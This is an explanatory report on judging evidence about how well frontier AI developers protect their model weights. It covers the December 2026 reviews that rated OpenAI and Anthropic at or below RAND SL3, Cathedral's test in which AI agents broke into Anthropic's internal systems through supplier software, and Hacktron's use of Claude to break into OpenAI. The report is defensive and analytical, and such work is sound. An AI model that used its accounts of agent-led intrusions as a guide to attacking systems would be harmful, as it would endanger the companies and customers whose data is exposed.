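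A developer's admission that it couldn't stop a state attacker is much stronger evidence. Suppose 60 per cent of developers that couldn't stop one would say so publicly, but only 10 per cent of those that could. The admission then reduces the chance that a developer could stop such an attacker from 50 per cent to 14 per cent. Fear of liability weakens this evidence a little. US state laws punish companies for misleading claims about compliance with a safety framework but not for understating their security, so a cautious lawyer may disclaim protection that the company actually has.

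The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, starting with the strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit with internal access | Particular controls existed and worked on the systems the auditor examined | The state of other systems, or that nobody deceived the auditor |
| Incident | A control failed in real use | How many similar failures nobody noticed |
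| Intrusion test | A particular team could, or couldn't, get into a particular system | What a stronger team with more time could do |
| Admission against interest | Which attackers the company doesn't claim to stop | That it stops the others |
| Outside rating without access | How the visible evidence compares with a common scale | Whether hidden controls exist or work |
| Company statement | What the company has promised | Whether it keeps the promise |

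The ranking is rough because the value of some evidence depends on the result. An incident is the best proof that a control failed, but a quiet year may mean very little. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that criminals have stolen a developer's weights. Criminals usually want to sell, leak or extort, so assume that 70 per cent of such thefts would become public. If none has, the chance falls to

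(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.11.

A state has good reason to keep a theft quiet. If only 10 per cent of state thefts became public, the absence of any known theft would lower the estimated chance of a state theft only from 30 per cent to 28 per cent. That absence is therefore fairly good evidence against theft by criminals, but almost no evidence against theft by states.

Intrusion tests have a similar limitation. They can prove that there was a way in, but a failed attempt shows only that one team didn't find one in the time available and under the rules it had to follow.

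An audit is among the strongest evidence that controls work only if the auditor can publish unwelcome findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR under which Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report. Readers of an audit need to know which terms applied when the auditor did the work, because the absence of criticism means little if the company could have removed it.

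### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government.

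Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their systems, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what a company needs against a state like China. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow model development. She also thinks the US government should help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise.

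Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her point about spending is hard to check because neither company appears to publish a security budget. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published four days before the newspaper's report, also supported compulsion. It argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

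#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If so, they are outside ratings, which are near the bottom of the ranking. Such a rating may be too low, because a reviewer without access can't give credit for controls the company keeps secret, or too high, because the reviewer can't see hidden failures. For example, nobody relying on public information in early 2026 could have known that Anthropic's biological weapons filters weren't running on its contractor platforms.

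The objection is weaker than it appears, because a reader could reach much the same rating from Anthropic's own documents. SL3 includes protection against insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover insiders who can get access to the weights. Unless its controls achieve more than it claims, the company doesn't fully meet SL3.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also supports the reviews' main conclusion. According to Faisal, the company wrote that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new combinations of undiscovered software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic therefore agrees with the reviews about states, but doesn't concede that ordinary criminals could steal the weights, which ASL-3 is meant to prevent.

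Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the higher bar. Anthropic was admitting its own shortfall, but it can't inspect its competitors' systems, so the statement is weaker evidence about them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable list of attackers it doesn't aim to stop, so OpenAI's rating depends much more on the newspaper's two anonymous sources and on Rosen.

#### How far to rely on the report

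Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Other outlets repeated the story within two days, but they relied on the same two sources, so their articles added no further evidence.

Retelling can also change the meaning. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) and *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) both give the rating as level three or slightly below. The summary above Mehta's article puts the companies "below the required" level 3, but the article itself puts them at or below it. No law requires SL3 either, since the EU dropped that requirement from the final version of its Code of Practice. A regulator who wants to act on the rating should work from the newspaper's wording or, preferably, the reviews themselves.

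EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. A company's rating can hide large differences in security between its models if, for instance, the company guards an unreleased model on an isolated cluster but runs an older one on several cloud services.

The rating is also of little help in judging the safety of secrets other than weights. Two days before the newspaper's report, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A foreign intelligence service may want those discoveries more than the models that made them. A description of a new attack on encryption might fill only a few pages, so a limit on outbound traffic would not protect it.

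### The Cathedral test

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft of Cathedral's report, which says the agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. A Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more detail about what the researchers reached.

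| System or data | Reached? | Source of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited parts of the sales, human resources and IT systems | Yes | Anthropic |
| Meeting transcripts, salaries and details of job offers | Yes | Cathedral |
| Slack messages discussing advanced AI models | Yes | Cathedral |
| Customers' and partners' business contacts, and basic user account records | Yes | Anthropic |
| Customers' messages to Claude and its answers | No | Anthropic |
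| Code for AI systems | No | Anthropic |
| Model weights | No | Anthropic |

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. It has found no sign that anyone else used the same flaws.

#### The disagreement

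Cathedral presented the result as a warning to American companies. It argued that if weaknesses in ordinary business software can expose one of the most advanced organisations, defenses have fallen badly behind new methods of attack. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules of its bug bounty programme and of not accurately disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

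The two disputes are separate, because breaking the rules to find a flaw does not make the flaw less serious. An outsider would need the programme's written terms and a complete log of the agents' actions to settle the dispute over rules, and the public accounts include neither. If Cathedral did leave actions out of its report, its description of how far it got is also less reliable.

The best available opinion on severity comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said outside applications connected to company systems are a difficult risk for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

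Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how people see the test. Cathedral has raised $160 million from investors and sells protection against the kind of attack it carried out. A senior Trump administration official, who asked to remain anonymous, said three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for security work. The official was shocked at how quickly the researchers got in. Anthropic had clashed with the administration earlier in the year and was defending its own reputation.

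#### What the test shows about weights

The 12-hour figure excludes several days that, according to Anthropic, the researchers first spent trying and failing to break into the company's own software. If that account is accurate, it is mildly reassuring about the software Anthropic builds. It is no reassurance to a customer whose contact details were in the sales system, because an attacker can choose the easiest route.

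The test is weak evidence that the weights are safe. The researchers didn't reach the weights, but no public account shows that they seriously tried. If they kept their access to a minimum, as Cathedral says, they may have stopped where a criminal would have continued. An intruder who has read internal messages and knows who works on which system is also better prepared to impersonate an employee or choose one to bribe.

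The test is much stronger evidence about the security of ideas than of weights. If Cathedral's account is right, its agents read discussions of advanced models without coming close to accessing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned in their study of algorithmic insights that ideas leak through this sort of material. A company can have excellent controls on its weights and still expose its research through a sales tool.

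Same-day detection is useful if it comes before the thief finishes copying the weights. Copying can take days under a tight limit on outbound traffic, which would leave time to react. If the limit is looser or the thief compresses the copy, an alert late in the day could come too late. A regulator should ask how many hours passed between the first intrusion and the first alert, and what share of the activity the monitoring missed, because the public accounts don't include either figure.

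In a similar case, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The two cases show that a small team with AI agents can break into parts of a leading developer's systems, so a group with fewer people than RAND's crime syndicates isn't necessarily a lesser threat.

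### Scorecards and the other developers

The best-known public scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to grade eight companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

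| Developer | Overall grade, December 2025 | Public evidence about the security of its weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | Its own risk reports, the December 2026 rating, Cathedral's test |
| OpenAI | C+ | The December 2026 rating, Hacktron's break-in |
| Google DeepMind | C | Its framework; the Ding case, which concerned documents |
| xAI | D | Its framework |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | No known rating or test |
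| Meta | D | Its framework; the leak of a model in March 2023 |
| DeepSeek | D | No known rating or test |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No known rating or test |

The grades are a poor guide to the risk of theft. None of the six areas is devoted to security, so a company could raise its overall grade by publishing more about the risks of its models without protecting them any better. The experts also couldn't inspect any company's storage systems. The grades are a year old, so they predate Anthropic's hardening effort and the test incidents of summer 2026. A customer choosing a supplier can use the index to see which companies explain their practices, but should ask about security separately.

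For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the evidence is mostly company statements. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends RAND levels for particular capabilities, rising to SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. This is more specific than most policies, but it doesn't show what level of security the company has achieved. xAI claimed in its August 2025 framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. No public outside rating or intrusion test appears to support or contradict that claim.

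The known incidents at these companies are old or concern something else. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google ended in April 2023 and consisted of documents. The Meta leak happened in March 2023, and the company has since reorganised its AI work and released new models. Both cases are reasons to ask what changed afterwards, but neither is much evidence about security in December 2026.

The accounts of the Financial Times report mention no rating for any of these three companies or for a Chinese developer. Reviewers may have looked at OpenAI and Anthropic first, or sources may have been willing to talk about them, so the missing ratings don't show that these two are worse protected. Anthropic also publishes much more about its weaknesses than most competitors, which gives critics more to quote. A regulator that penalised companies more for admitting weaknesses than for staying silent would encourage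 them to disclose less.

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of leading models, so nobody needs to steal those. Weights they have not published, training methods and customer data could still be stolen, and there appears to be almost no public evidence on how secure these are.

### A judgement on Anthropic

Anthropic is the best worked example because it has the most public evidence of any developer. That evidence supports very different conclusions about whether its model weights are safe from criminals and whether they are safe from states.

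#### Are the weights safe from criminals?

The best evidence that Anthropic's controls work is the rating at or just below SL3, since the reviewers had no obvious reason to flatter the company. The failed attacks on its own software also suggest that the controls work, as does the lack of any reported theft, since criminals would probably have tried to profit from one. The 2026 hardening effort is further evidence, although outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how thorough it was.

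The best evidence against the controls is Cathedral's success with business software. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in the spring also found a way around the controls, and Anthropic learned of that problem from a tip. Neither group got any model weights, but both cases show that Anthropic had overlooked routes into its systems, and a criminal group needs only one that leads further in.

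The claim is probably true for criminals who attack from outside, though no independent reviewer with access has publicly confirmed it. It is much less certain for criminals who recruit an employee. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop an insider with access to the weights, and a gang can bribe such a person without a state's resources. A customer or official who hears that the weights are safe from criminals should ask whether that includes criminals with help inside the company.

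#### Are the weights safe from states?

There is little evidence that the controls work. Two-party approval, traffic limits and the hardening effort would make theft slower and more expensive for a state, and some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. No theft by a state is known, but that is very weak evidence that the controls work.

Anthropic itself admits that its safeguards don't aim to stop states that target the company, which counts against the claim. The reported rating and Rosen's assessment agree with this admission, but they aren't fully independent of it, because reviewers without internal access probably relied partly on what Anthropic had published. Still, a company has little reason to understate its security in a document that customers, investors and competitors read.

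The claim therefore fails on the company's own evidence. An official planning for the consequences of theft should assume that a highly capable state could steal the weights if it made this a priority. The evidence doesn't show that a state has stolen them, or that any given attempt would succeed.

An audit with access could change both conclusions. To change the one about criminals, auditors would need to try to reach the weights through suppliers and through a cooperating employee, and the result would have to be published even if they succeeded. To change the one about states, they would need skills and intelligence that few private firms have, which is one reason to take up Rosen's suggestion of government help. The EU's AI Office can start sooner, because Anthropic signed the Code of Practice and so has to give the office its full Security Goal, which states which attackers its security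 aims to stop. Officials can compare that document with the exclusions in the company's Risk Reports and ask about any difference.
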